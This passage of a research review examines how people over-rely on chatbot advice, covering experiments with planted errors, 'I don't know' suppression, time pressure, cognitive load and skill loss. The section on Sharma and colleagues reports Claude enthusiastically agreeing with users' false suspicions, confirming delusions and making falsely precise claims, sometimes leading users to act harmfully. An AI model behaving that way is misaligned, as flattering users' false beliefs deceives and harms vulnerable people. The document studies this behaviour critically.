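People with the chatbot rated their overall confidence at 77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.3 for people who worked alone. This 11.7-point difference is about twice the gain in accuracy. Average confidence exceeded average accuracy by about 20 points among people who worked alone and about 26 among those with the chatbot, so the chatbot group was slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. The comparison between confidence and accuracy is rough because a general confidence rating is not quite an estimate of how many answers are right.

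Confidence also varied little with the chatbot's errors. People who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident. In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave asked for a rating after every problem and found that people were about as confident when the chatbot had been wrong as when it had been right. Still, among answers given with the chatbot available, those that people felt surer about were more often correct.

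### Paying people to be careful

The participants in the first experiment had little reason to take care. In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave recruited 450 people online and gave about half of them 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer. They also told that half after each problem whether their answer was right. Everyone worked on one problem without the chatbot, for comparison.

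| | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected wrong advice after opening the chat | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Followed right advice after opening the chat | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Correct without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Reward and feedback together more than doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong advice, without making them more suspicious of correct advice. General distrust of the chatbot would have lowered acceptance of both, so people seem to have examined the answers more closely. This is evidence against the idea that a chatbot's answer always stops people from thinking. Even with both reward and feedback, though, people followed wrong advice 58% of the time.

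When the chatbot was wrong, people who were paid and got feedback were 19 points less accurate than without it, compared with 12 points for the others. The paid group did much better alone, so they had more right answers to lose. By the same break-even calculation, the chatbot has to be right about 31% of the time to help people without rewards or feedback, and 53% of the time to help people with them. Both figures are uncertain because each person solved only one problem without the chatbot, but the direction makes sense, since people who do better alone need a more reliable chatbot to benefit from it.

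Since the same people received both the reward and the feedback, the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Jones and colleagues' students, who had no financial reason to be careful, learned to resist a consistently wrong chatbot only when they got feedback, so information about errors may matter more than money. Shaw and Nave's participants also had little time to learn, because each of them faced only about three problems on which the chatbot was wrong. (In the second experiment, a time limit left people following wrong advice about as often as before.)

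Across all three experiments, when people opened the chat and it gave a wrong answer, they followed it 73.2% of the time, rejected it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still answered incorrectly 7.1% of the time. Shaw and Nave count the first outcome as surrender and the second as offloading.

What people do before they accept an error gives a better idea of how they were thinking. Liu and colleagues tracked how people used a chatbot with planted errors. Those who accepted few errors tended to read the task carefully at the start and to work more independently after checking the reply, while those who accepted many kept going back to the chatbot's text throughout the task. This fits Shaw and Nave's distinction, although people who found the task harder may simply have needed to look back more often.

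### Doctors who answered first

None of Shaw and Nave's participants committed to an answer before consulting the chatbot, so their study can't show which of them changed their minds. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) provides the missing comparison with 736 pairs of answers, each giving a doctor's response to a medical case before and after seeing a language model's advice.

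When a doctor was right at first and the model was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 64.6% of the time (margin of error 51% to 78%) and gave it up about 35% of the time. When the doctor was wrong at first and the model was right, the doctor adopted the model's answer 64.3% of the time. Good advice therefore changed doctors' answers nearly twice as often as bad advice did. Expertise seems to have helped doctors tell good advice from bad, but they still often accepted bad advice.

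Much depended on whether the doctors thought that a source cited by the model supported its answer.

| | No supporting source | Supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong at first, adopted right advice | 34% | 77% |
| Right at first, resisted wrong advice | 92% | 35% |

When no source seemed to support the advice, doctors almost never gave up a right answer, but they also ignored most of the good advice. When a source did seem to support it, they accepted most advice, good or bad. The doctors themselves judged whether a source supported the advice, and those who already found the advice convincing may have read the source generously, so the result doesn't establish that citations cause overreliance. It differs from Kim and colleagues' finding that sources helped people reject wrong answers about general knowledge. The doctors had to rate each source, whereas most of Kim and colleagues' participants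 never opened one, so the two studies may have measured different uses of a citation.

### Losing "I don't know"

People who don't know an answer can also say so. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied this in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*; Shaw and Nave did not measure it. They ran five experiments with 3,132 people, who answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon or the vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. They chose details that people seldom write about online so that a language model would tend to make up answers. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong.

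In the first experiment, people who could not consult the model declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. The live model sometimes failed to reply, so the researchers repeated the experiment with saved replies, all of them wrong. This time the share of "I don't know" and similar responses fell from 44% to 3%.

The next experiment (Study 2 in the paper) also recorded confidence. These are the results for people with no money at stake:

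| | No AI | AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 10% |
| Average confidence (0 to 100) | 29.6 | 75.9 |

People without AI gave wrong answers to about 55% of the questions, and people with AI to about 89%. Of the extra 34 wrong answers per hundred, about 16 replaced an "I don't know" and about 18 replaced an answer that would have been right. Marcoccia and colleagues infer that people gave up answers they knew or could have worked out, but some of these right answers were probably good guesses. For example, the researchers accepted green, brown or blue as the turtle's color, so anyone who imagined an ordinary turtle got that question right.

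In the other half of this experiment, people earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and lost nothing for "I don't know". With money at stake, people with AI asked for its advice slightly less often (4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4) and gave more right answers (17% instead of 10%), but they still answered "I don't know" to only 2% of the questions. On these averages, someone without AI would have lost about 8 cents over the six questions and someone with it about 38 cents. Either would have lost nothing by answering "I don't know" every time, so people guessed too readily even without a chatbot.

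Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that people had forgotten about the money, so in another experiment they reminded participants before every question. With money at stake, people answered "I don't know" 41% of the time without AI and 8% with it. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search engines, and the figures were 39% and 7%. A wrong answer can therefore stop people from admitting ignorance even when they didn't ask for it.

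In some of the experiments, money made people a little more willing to decline, by about the same amount with AI as without it. The researchers had predicted that AI would weaken this effect.

### What rigged questions can show

Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions the model would get wrong so they could rule out the explanation that people answered "I don't know" less often because of "sensible delegation to a reliable tool". They argue that this can't be the explanation, since the advice was usually wrong.

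This argument is flawed because the participants, unlike the researchers, did not know that the model was nearly always wrong. Nobody told them, and they received no feedback on their answers. Most people would expect a chatbot to know what colour a film's football team wears, and that expectation is often correct. When Marcoccia and colleagues put the same six questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, these stronger models were frequently right, though all three failed on Monica's vehicle. A participant who trusted the advice may therefore have acted reasonably, even though the advice was wrong.

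When nothing was at stake, a wrong answer was no worse than "I don't know", so someone with any suggestion at all might as well write it down. The fall from 44% to 3% is therefore weak evidence about judgement by itself. The confidence ratings are stronger evidence, because people had no such reason to report feeling sure. The experiments with money are also stronger evidence. People gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, so they could expect to gain by answering only if the answer was more likely right than wrong. People with AI answered nearly everything, which makes sense only if they thought the advice was usually good.

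The experiments show that an available answer can remove people's doubt on questions where doubt would have been correct. They can't show how often this happens in ordinary use, where most answers are right. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when advice is usually correct. With a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, most of the extra answers people gave would be correct.

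The cause is also uncertain. The researchers suggest that people may trust the AI, that a ready answer may make committing to one seem easier, or that fluency may suppress the feeling that normally makes people pause. They did not vary the wording of the advice, so the results don't favour the fluency explanation over the other two, and a plain list of one-word suggestions might have had the same effect.

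Another difference is that people can check answers to the reasoning problems by thinking, but not answers to the film questions. Someone who doubts "100 minutes" can work through the widget problem again, but can't work out what Monica drives. The earlier rule for when a check is worth making depends on the chance that a moment's reflection would catch the error, which is high for the widgets and close to zero for the car. This may be why reward and feedback helped Shaw and Nave's participants so much, while money alone made only a modest difference to people answering questions about films. For the car, a careful person would have had to look elsewhere or admit not knowing, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone looked elsewhere.

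Most everyday questions probably fall between these extremes. The woman with the boiler can check the chatbot's arithmetic, but she can't tell by reasoning alone whether its savings figure is right. *The Decision to Verify* describes an experiment in which people compared consumer products using either an ordinary search engine or a search tool based on a language model. Those using the language model tended to accept its first answer, even on hard tasks where it was often wrong.

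### What people do in real conversations

Outside the laboratory, researchers don't plant errors and usually don't know which answers are wrong, but they can count how often people question what a chatbot has written. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, did this with two public collections of conversations, one that people had shared online and one from users who had agreed to let researchers study their chats. They examined 368,644 cases in which a chatbot made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user's next message engaged with it.

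Users visibly questioned the answer in 28.7% of these cases, either by asking for support ("Are you sure?") or by disputing it, and carried on in the rest. A language model sorted the messages. A human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of those it labelled as questioning the answer, but nobody measured how many it missed.

This figure can't be compared with the 20% or 42% of wrong answers that people rejected in the experiments, because Biswas and Lin did not assess whether the chatbots' answers in the transcripts were true. Questioning 28.7% of the answers could be plenty if most were right and people questioned the wrong ones, but it would offer little protection if people mainly questioned correct answers.

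The count misses some scrutiny and some acceptance. A user who looks up a claim on another website, finds it correct and carries on is counted as simply accepting it. Biswas and Lin could study only answers that received a reply, so their data exclude anyone who read an answer, believed it and closed the window, as must happen with many quick factual questions. People who share a conversation online may also have chosen it because something in it was surprising or wrong.

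Scrutiny varied widely between conversations. Among conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, the tenth with the most scrutiny had it in more than 70% of those exchanges. This group included 14.0% of conversations that began with a request for technical help, but only 5.2% of those that began with a request for writing. Someone whose program crashes knows at once that the advice was wrong, whereas a weak paragraph may never cause its author any trouble. In some tasks, real users may therefore resemble the participants who got feedback, and in others those who got none.

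The phrasing of an answer had little to do with whether people questioned it. For example, people checked only slightly more often when an answer expressed doubt. Biswas and Lin could predict users' reactions from such features only a little better than chance. Their predictions were somewhat better when based on the topic, the kind of request and the point in the conversation. They counted particular phrases and links, so they did not test fluency, but their results give no sign that wording is the main influence on whether people check.

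Chatbots also gave users little to check. Only 1.33% of the answers contained an explicit link, while 31.9% contained language that seemed to appeal to research, experts or some other authority. The 31.9% is probably too high, because only about two-thirds of a small sample of these answers actually made such an appeal. Even after that correction, there would be about 16 answers with an appeal to authority for every answer with a link. The 1.33% is probably too low, because the saved transcripts don't always keep the sources that users saw on screen. Only 0.5% of answers from Perplexity, a search service that normally displays its sources, contained a link in this data. More links would not necessarily lead to more checking. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and notes that few people inspect the sources they are given.

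### When the false belief is the user's own

In all the experiments, the error started with the chatbot, but in ordinary use it may start with a user who looks to the chatbot for agreement. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for the effects of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had language models classify the conversations and summarise the patterns.

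They looked for "disempowerment", by which they mean that a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that are not really their own, or having acted against their values. Neither relying on a chatbot nor losing a skill counts by itself. Since a transcript rarely shows what someone came to believe, they mainly measured the potential for harm. Severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality, as when Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied made-up information, appeared in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300). Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% (about one in 2,100).

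Sharma and colleagues think the second figure is probably too low, because people who are misled seldom come back to say so. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, even a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 conversations a day.

These figures don't measure how often people accept wrong answers. If Claude had given the woman with the boiler the wrong savings figure and she had thanked it and left, the transcript would not have shown that she now believed something false. Sharma and colleagues were looking for more serious cases, including users who came to believe that the police or intelligence agencies were watching them. Some of these users ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result.

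People also came to hold such beliefs differently than in the experiments. Most often, Claude enthusiastically agreed with something the user already suspected, the user built on that agreement, and the claims grew as the conversation went on. Claude seldom invented the falsehood. Next most often, it made falsely precise claims about things nobody could know, such as what an acquaintance was secretly thinking. A planted error in a reasoning problem does not reproduce any of this, because the person solving it has no stake in the answer.

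The risk was concentrated in personal conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of conversations about software, which made up about 40% of all use. This pattern fits the earlier prediction that chatbots mislead people most where mistakes are hardest to discover, but it may also arise because people bring more distress and more fixed beliefs to personal conversations.

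The problem would not have shown up in users' ratings. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average when people had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, for instance after sending a former partner a message that Claude had written. People evidently marked Claude down for harm they had noticed, but those who had just adopted a false belief did not realize anything was wrong.

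## Whether overload makes people rely on chatbots more

Most of the people in these experiments had only one task. The woman with the boiler may be asking about heat pumps between two meetings, with a child off school. If overload makes people rely on chatbots more, the experiments understate the risk for someone like her. But overload could also make people rely on chatbots less, because a chatbot's answer is one more thing to read, and a person with no attention to spare may ignore it.

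### Doubt takes attention

The idea that busy people believe more of what they read goes back to experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert. In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) drew on Spinoza's suggestion that people accept a statement as they understand it and can reject it only afterwards. Descartes had held that people understand first and then judge. If rejecting a statement is a separate step that takes effort, interrupting people should leave them believing false statements without harming their memory of true ones.

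In one experiment, participants read statements about words in the Hopi language, such as "A tica is a fox", each followed by the word "true" or "false". Sometimes a tone sounded and they had to respond to it at once. Later they tried to recall which statements had been true. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) report in *Believe It or Not* that the interruption cut correct recall of false statements from 55% to 35%, while recall of true ones hardly changed (55% without it and 58% with it).

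Gilbert and two colleagues then showed in *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993) that distraction could affect decisions. People read crime reports containing statements labelled as false, and recommended a prison sentence. Some also had to watch for the digit 5 among numbers moving across the screen. According to the online essay collection Read the Sequences, undistracted readers recommended 7.03 years when the false statements made the crime look worse and 6.03 years when they excused it. Distracted readers recommended nearly twice as long a sentence when the false statements made the crime look worse as when they excused it.

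Hasson and colleagues suspected that Gilbert's choice of statements explained his results. If you learn that a tica is not a fox, you still don't know what a tica is, so you can only remember the original sentence and that it was false. Learning that a man does not own a television is more informative, because most people own one. In an experiment with 20 students, interruptions impaired memory for uninformative false statements, as Gilbert had found, but not for informative ones.

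A second experiment, with 16 students, suggested that people can understand a claim without believing it. After reading that a man "thinks that things turn out for the best", the students would be quicker to recognise a word like "optimist" if they knew the statement was true than if they had not yet learned whether it was. This fits the view, which *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims* traces to Descartes, that people can remember a claim without having judged whether it is true. The woman could then remember that the chatbot told her £600 without believing the figure.

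*Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* tested larger groups, some of whom read fact-checks under cognitive load. Load made little difference when a fact-check confirmed a true claim. Average belief was 4.03 among people who had not seen the fact-check, 5.49 among those who read it undistracted and 5.11 among those who read it under load. When a fact-check corrected a false claim, undistracted readers believed the claim less than people who had not seen the fact-check, but readers under load believed it just as much as those people did. If readers under load had accepted the false claim automatically and failed to reject it, one would expect them to believe it more than people who had not seen the fact-check, and they did not.

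In all of this research, the experimenters told people which statements were false. A chatbot that makes a mistake gives no such notice, so the findings apply most directly to warnings and corrections. Suppose the chatbot tells the woman she will save £600 a year and then adds that the figure is out of date. This correction is uninformative, like the one about the tica, because the true figure could be almost anything. If her phone rings at that moment, she may remember the £600 and forget the warning. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* applies Gilbert's theory to health advice in general, on the grounds that people looking for it online are often stressed or in a hurry. That is plausible, but Gilbert's experiments did not test whether distracted people miss errors that nobody has pointed out.

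Research on automation comes closer to that question. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concludes that people monitor an automated system poorly, which it calls complacency, when they have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. The same could happen to someone using a chatbot while doing other work. But unlike an operator, who can let a machine run without looking at it, a chatbot user normally has to read the answer to use it, so she is more likely to neglect the source behind the answer.

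### Thirty seconds to answer

Shaw and Nave predicted that time pressure would make people rely on a chatbot more. In their second experiment, they gave 485 people the same kind of reasoning problems as before and set a 30-second limit for about half of the participants. Everyone could consult the chatbot on all but one problem, which served as a comparison.

| | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
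| Opened the chat | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed right advice after opening the chat | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed wrong advice after opening the chat | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Correct without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |

The time limit clearly made the problems harder, but people did not consult the chatbot or follow its wrong answers more often. If anything, they followed its right answers less. This may not mean they distrusted the advice, because Shaw and Nave counted running out of time as a wrong answer, and some people may have read the right answer too late to enter it. If others ran out of time after reading a wrong answer, the 72.3% figure would understate how readily people in a hurry accept errors. The difference between the two kinds of advice was also small enough to be due to chance.

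Shaw and Nave report that time pressure lowered people's accuracy less when they used a chatbot that gave correct answers. People who used it at least twice got 71.3% of the problems right under time pressure when its answers were correct, compared with 46.9% for people working alone with unlimited time. The time limit lowered these users' scores by about 9 points, compared with about 17 for people who used the chatbot once or never.

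This comparison makes the chatbot look more helpful than it was, because people's own behavior determined which group they were in. Someone who kept running out of time before opening the chat would count as a rare user. When Shaw and Nave pooled their three experiments and included everyone, they estimated that time pressure lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both without the chatbot and when the chatbot was right. A correct chatbot still raised scores enough to make up for that loss.

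*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), by Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, did find that people overrelied more on an older kind of AI adviser when they were under time pressure. Participants played doctors who prescribed medicines to sick aliens by applying written rules. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. The researchers defined overreliance as giving the AI's answer when it was wrong or second-best.

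In their larger experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with no clock or with timers counting down on the screen.

| | No timers | Timers |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance when the advice came with the puzzle | 41% | 59% |
| Overreliance when people answered first | 36% | 44% |
| Score with no AI (best possible 100) | 66 | 51 |
| Score when the advice came with the puzzle | 77 | 74 |
| Seconds per puzzle when the advice came with it | 76 | 41 |

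When the advice came with the puzzle, time pressure raised overreliance by 18 points but lowered the score by only 3, compared with 15 without AI. The drop was small partly because a second-best medicine still earned half marks. People also worked nearly twice as fast. At those speeds they would treat about 29 aliens in a 20-minute shift instead of 16, with almost the same average score. Relying on the adviser was a good tradeoff when many patients were waiting, but it would not have been if a single wrong prescription could kill.

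An earlier experiment with 159 people gave a weaker result. Swaroop and colleagues had the same people alternate between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Overreliance on advice that came with the puzzle was 56% with timers and 51% without, a difference that could be due to chance. But people who had worked with a timer kept working fast after it was removed. If this kind of habit lasts, someone who learns to skim chatbot answers on busy days may also skim them on quiet days. The experiment followed people for only 20 minutes, which is too short to test this.

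A difference in effort may explain why time pressure increased overreliance in one study but not the other. The alien doctors saw the recommendation already displayed in a red box. Shaw and Nave's participants had to open a chat, enter the question and read the reply, all within 30 seconds, so consulting the chatbot used up some of their limited time. AI summaries at the top of search results are more like the red box, because users don't have to ask for them. However, the two tasks also differed in other ways, and neither team varied how much effort it took to get advice, so this explanation is still untested.

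### Why hurry is only a stand-in for overload

Someone with 30 seconds to solve a single puzzle is short of time but doesn't have too much to read. Shaw and Nave's participants had nothing to sort through, so the chatbot could save them only the work of thinking. The woman with the boiler has ten web pages that disagree, and a chatbot could also spare her the work of sorting through them.

A deadline also makes checking impossible once it passes, whereas an overloaded person can usually still check an answer by putting off other work. She may check the answers where a mistake would matter most and skip the rest, which a time limit on every item prevents. Studies of time pressure could therefore overstate or understate the effect of overload.

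A proper test would vary how much people have to deal with while they use a chatbot, for instance by giving some people two sources to read and others twelve, or by adding a second task. Very few experiments have done anything like this, and the closest ones measured something other than reliance on the chatbot.

*Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) varied cognitive load within a chatbot conversation to study status quo bias, a preference for whichever option is presented as the current one. Before making a choice, some people went through a complex dialogue that their choice didn't depend on. They found the conversation much more demanding, but the added load did not change whether the bias appeared. We can learn little about reliance from this result, because the chatbot was not recommending answers that people could accept or reject.

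Other studies measured reliance but kept the load fixed. Liu and colleagues gave everyone time limits tight enough to make the chatbot necessary, so they had no group with looser limits for comparison. *The Decision to Verify* gave 199 people both a chatbot and web search, and recorded the pages they visited to see how often they checked the chatbot's answers. This is a realistic way to measure scrutiny, but the study examined the chatbot's warmth and the users' characteristics, not how much people had to read.

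To test whether overload strengthens the effect of fluency, an experiment would have to vary both overload and how well the chatbot writes. If overloaded people accepted clumsy answers as often as polished ones, they would be relying on the chatbot because they were overloaded, not because it wrote well.

### Whether chatbots lighten the load

Chatbots are supposed to reduce the amount people have to read, and there is some evidence that they do. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked people to imagine running a delivery business and having to choose between pairs of SUVs. The best vehicle was the one with the most cargo space for its length. Some used an ordinary search engine, and others used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered questions directly but could not hold a conversation.

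To compare the ratio of cargo space to length for a Jeep Wrangler and its rival, someone using a search engine might look up each figure separately and calculate the ratios. A language model user can ask for the comparison in a single question. People using the language model finished sooner, made fewer but more complex queries and were more satisfied. When its information was right, they chose about as accurately as people using web search.

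The last choice, which included a 2020 Toyota 4Runner, was designed to elicit an error from the model. The model tended to give the 4Runner's cargo space with the rear seats up, but the task called for the space with them folded down. It therefore ranked the roomier vehicle as the smaller one, and many people relied on that ranking and chose wrongly. Someone comparing websites might have noticed two different figures for the same car. Users of the language model could have used the time they saved to look for such conflicts, but as a group they finished earlier instead.

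In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues found that colouring doubtful passages in the answers helped people catch errors without slowing them down. This suggests that people missed errors partly because they did not know where to look, which supports the earlier argument that uniform prose makes it hard to see where a few minutes of checking would help most. The model dates from early 2023. Current chatbots would make fewer such mistakes, but they should save at least as much effort.

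A chatbot saves less effort when its answers are long. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), Friedman, Wang and colleagues had 24 professionals judge whether a chatbot had answered 15 critical-thinking questions correctly. The researchers put an error in seven of the answers by changing the conclusion but not the reasoning before it, so a careful reader could see that the conclusion didn't follow. The professionals caught an estimated 25% of the errors in short answers, 54% in medium ones and 31% in long ones.

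One explanation is that short answers gave people too little to check and long ones gave them too much. But there were only seven wrong answers spread over three lengths, so some errors may have been easier to spot than others. The margins of error also overlap. The longest answer was only 150 words, about half the length of the average reply in the contest between chatbots and debaters.

Clutter can build up over hours of ordinary work with a chatbot. In *Precision Proactivity*, Lepine, Kim and colleagues (2025) recorded 34 finance professionals using GPT-4o to value a company. They distinguished two sources of cognitive load. Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the task, for example when many figures depend on one another. Extraneous load comes from how information is presented, for example when a reply mixes several topics or goes off topic.

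Using more of the chatbot's text was associated with better work. Both kinds of load were associated with worse work, but the association was about three times as strong for extraneous load. The best predictor of decline was the chatbot changing the subject, for example by answering a question about borrowing costs and then adding an unrequested analysis of competitors. The addition may be useful, but the analyst has to read it, decide whether it matters and return to what she was doing.

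Lepine and colleagues estimated load from the transcripts, using software that tracked how topics were connected, and did not measure what anyone felt. They also did not vary the chatbot's behaviour, so an analyst who was already confused might have produced both a messy conversation and a poor valuation. Some of their results support this explanation. Cluttered questions tended to bring cluttered replies, but they found no reliable sign that cluttered replies led to more cluttered questions. Once either side of the conversation became disorganised, it tended to stay that way.

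In this study, as extraneous load rose, the more experienced professionals used more of the chatbot's text than the less experienced did. They seem to have relied on it more under load, but not necessarily too much, because using the text was associated with better work and they may have been choosing the good parts. The less experienced gained more from each bit of text they used, but clutter also hurt them more.

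### When advice is the burden

People can also respond to a demanding adviser by ignoring it. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 455 people made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or paying off debts. They gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's message and could change their answer. The AI gave some people advice every time, but showed others "No advice available" on two of the first six decisions. Everyone received advice on the last two, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the recommended option.

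| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skills highly: accepted advice | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else: accepted advice | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| People who rated their financial skills highly: mental burden (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.14 |
| Everyone else: mental burden (1 to 5) | 2.81 | 2.81 |

Among the 115 people who considered themselves skilled, those who always got advice had a heavier burden and accepted the advice less often than those whose AI began to abstain partway through. The difference among the other participants was smaller and could be due to chance. The advice was always sound, so rejecting it never prevented an error. When the self-rated experts started with a poor answer, those who always got advice accepted it 57% of the time early on and 41% later. The other self-rated experts accepted it slightly more often after the AI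 began to abstain than before.

Wolczynski and colleagues argue that weighing each recommendation against one's own judgement is tiring, and that confident people eventually stop doing it. People who reported a heavier burden accepted less advice. But the researchers estimate that self-rated experts' lighter burden accounts for only 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point difference in acceptance. They also asked about burden after all the decisions were over, so some people may have found the session tiring because they had kept disagreeing with the AI.

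This result need not conflict with the idea that overload increases reliance, because the participants had answered before the advice arrived. Keeping their answer took no further work, while weighing the advice did. The woman with the boiler has no answer yet, and if she ignores the chatbot she has to go back to ten web pages. An overloaded person who does whatever takes the least effort would therefore accept the chatbot's answer to a question she hasn't thought about and ignore its comments on a decision she has already made.

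## What experiments find when the chatbot is taken away

People's scores while they use a chatbot combine their own ability with the chatbot's. To separate the two, experimenters randomly assign some people to practise with a chatbot and others without one, then take the chatbot away and give everyone the same test. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, apart from chance differences, so a reliable difference on the test must come from how people practised. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), these experiments have repeatedly found that people with a chatbot do better than the others during practice but the same or worse afterwards, though the result depends heavily on the kind of help the chatbot gives.

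A lower test score doesn't necessarily mean that anyone lost an ability. Suppose two pupils can each solve six fraction problems out of ten. One practises alone and improves to eight, while the other copies a chatbot's answers and stays at six. The second pupil ends up two problems behind, but she is no worse than before and could still do the practice she missed. Only a score below six would show a loss, so experimenters who want to detect one have to test people before the practice as well as after it.

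### Fifteen minutes of fractions

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems, ranging from 3/5 + 1/4 to three-step calculations. About half of them could consult GPT-5, which already had each problem and its solution, so they only had to type "answer?" to get it. Everyone then did three more problems without the chatbot. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

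Those who had used the chatbot solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for the control group, who had worked alone throughout. The chatbot users skipped more of these problems (20%, compared with 11%), but they also got fewer of the ones they attempted right (71%, compared with 83%), so skipping doesn't explain the whole gap.

However, the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. Someone who couldn't add fractions would be excluded from the control group but could stay in the chatbot group by using the chatbot's answers. Together with a simple attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 controls but only 6 of the 191 chatbot users, so the control group lost many more of its weakest members. If everyone excluded had scored zero on the test, putting them back would bring both groups to about 55%. That assumption is extreme,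 but it means the first experiment can't establish harm on its own.

In the second experiment, with 667 people, Liu, Christian and colleagues screened everyone with three easy problems before the chatbot appeared. They then excluded 12% of chatbot users and 13% of controls. This time chatbot users solved 71% of the test problems and controls 77%. The test had three problems, so chatbot users gave about one fewer right answer for every six people. They skipped 10% of the problems and controls 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

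Even this smaller gap may not come entirely from the chatbot. The researchers encouraged the controls to use pen and paper and take their time, but the chatbot users' instructions did not include this advice. One of the three test problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had also appeared during practice. The controls had tried to solve it themselves and had seen the solution if they got it wrong, whereas many chatbot users had probably just asked for the answer.

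Chatbot users who mainly asked for answers scored 11 points lower on the final fractions test than on the screening problems, while controls scored about the same on both. But all the screening problems took one step, and two of the three test problems took more, so the controls had probably improved with practice to keep up their scores. Adults are also unlikely to forget how to add fractions in 15 minutes. Missed practice or a lack of effort explains the result better than lost ability.

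### People who asked for answers

After the second experiment, Liu, Christian and colleagues asked the chatbot users how they had used it. The table shows how each group did on the final test.

| Use of the chatbot | Share of chatbot users | Problems solved | Problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| None | 12% | 89% | 7% |
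| Control group | – | 77% | 7% |

The loss was concentrated among people who asked for answers, while those who asked for hints did about as well as the controls. This fits the distinction between surrendering a task and getting help with part of it. But people chose how to use the chatbot, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Those who said they never used it scored 12 points higher than the controls, who had no chatbot. Leaving a chatbot unused doesn't improve someone's skill with fractions, so these people were probably better at them or more interested to begin with. Similarly, people who asked for answers may have been weaker at fractions or more eager to finish.

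All the groups had done similarly well on the screening problems, but three easy problems are too crude a measure to distinguish someone who is good at fractions from someone who is barely competent. The 6-point difference between everyone offered the chatbot and everyone not offered it is therefore a better estimate of the chatbot's effect than the 12-point difference between the people who asked for answers and the controls.

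### Giving up sooner

The third experiment used reading questions instead of fractions. The 201 participants read pairs of short texts that disagreed, for example about whether esports are sports, and chose how the writer of one would respond to the other. They answered five questions with or without GPT-5, then three alone. Former chatbot users got 76% right, and controls got 89%. Former chatbot users also skipped 8% of the questions, compared with 1% for controls. The researchers counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip, because that was too little time to read the texts.

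Reading comprehension is closer to general reasoning than fractions are, and each question came with new texts, so nobody could do well by remembering earlier answers. But the questions all had the same format, which the controls had practised on their own. The controls had also seen a panel of test-taking tips that the chatbot users had not.

Liu, Christian and colleagues propose two reasons why people might give up sooner after using a chatbot. People who get answers in seconds may come to feel that a problem shouldn't take minutes. They may also never discover what they can do alone, and so give up on problems they could have solved. The experiments did not test either explanation. People may also give up because losing a useful tool is annoying, especially if they are paid a flat fee and have no reason to struggle. In the second experiment, the control group lost a panel of three worked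 examples, but that is a much smaller loss than a chatbot that can solve every problem.

All the tests came immediately after participants lost access to the chatbot. We don't know whether they would still have given up sooner the next morning, or whether months of daily use would make the effect stronger or weaker.

### A term of school mathematics

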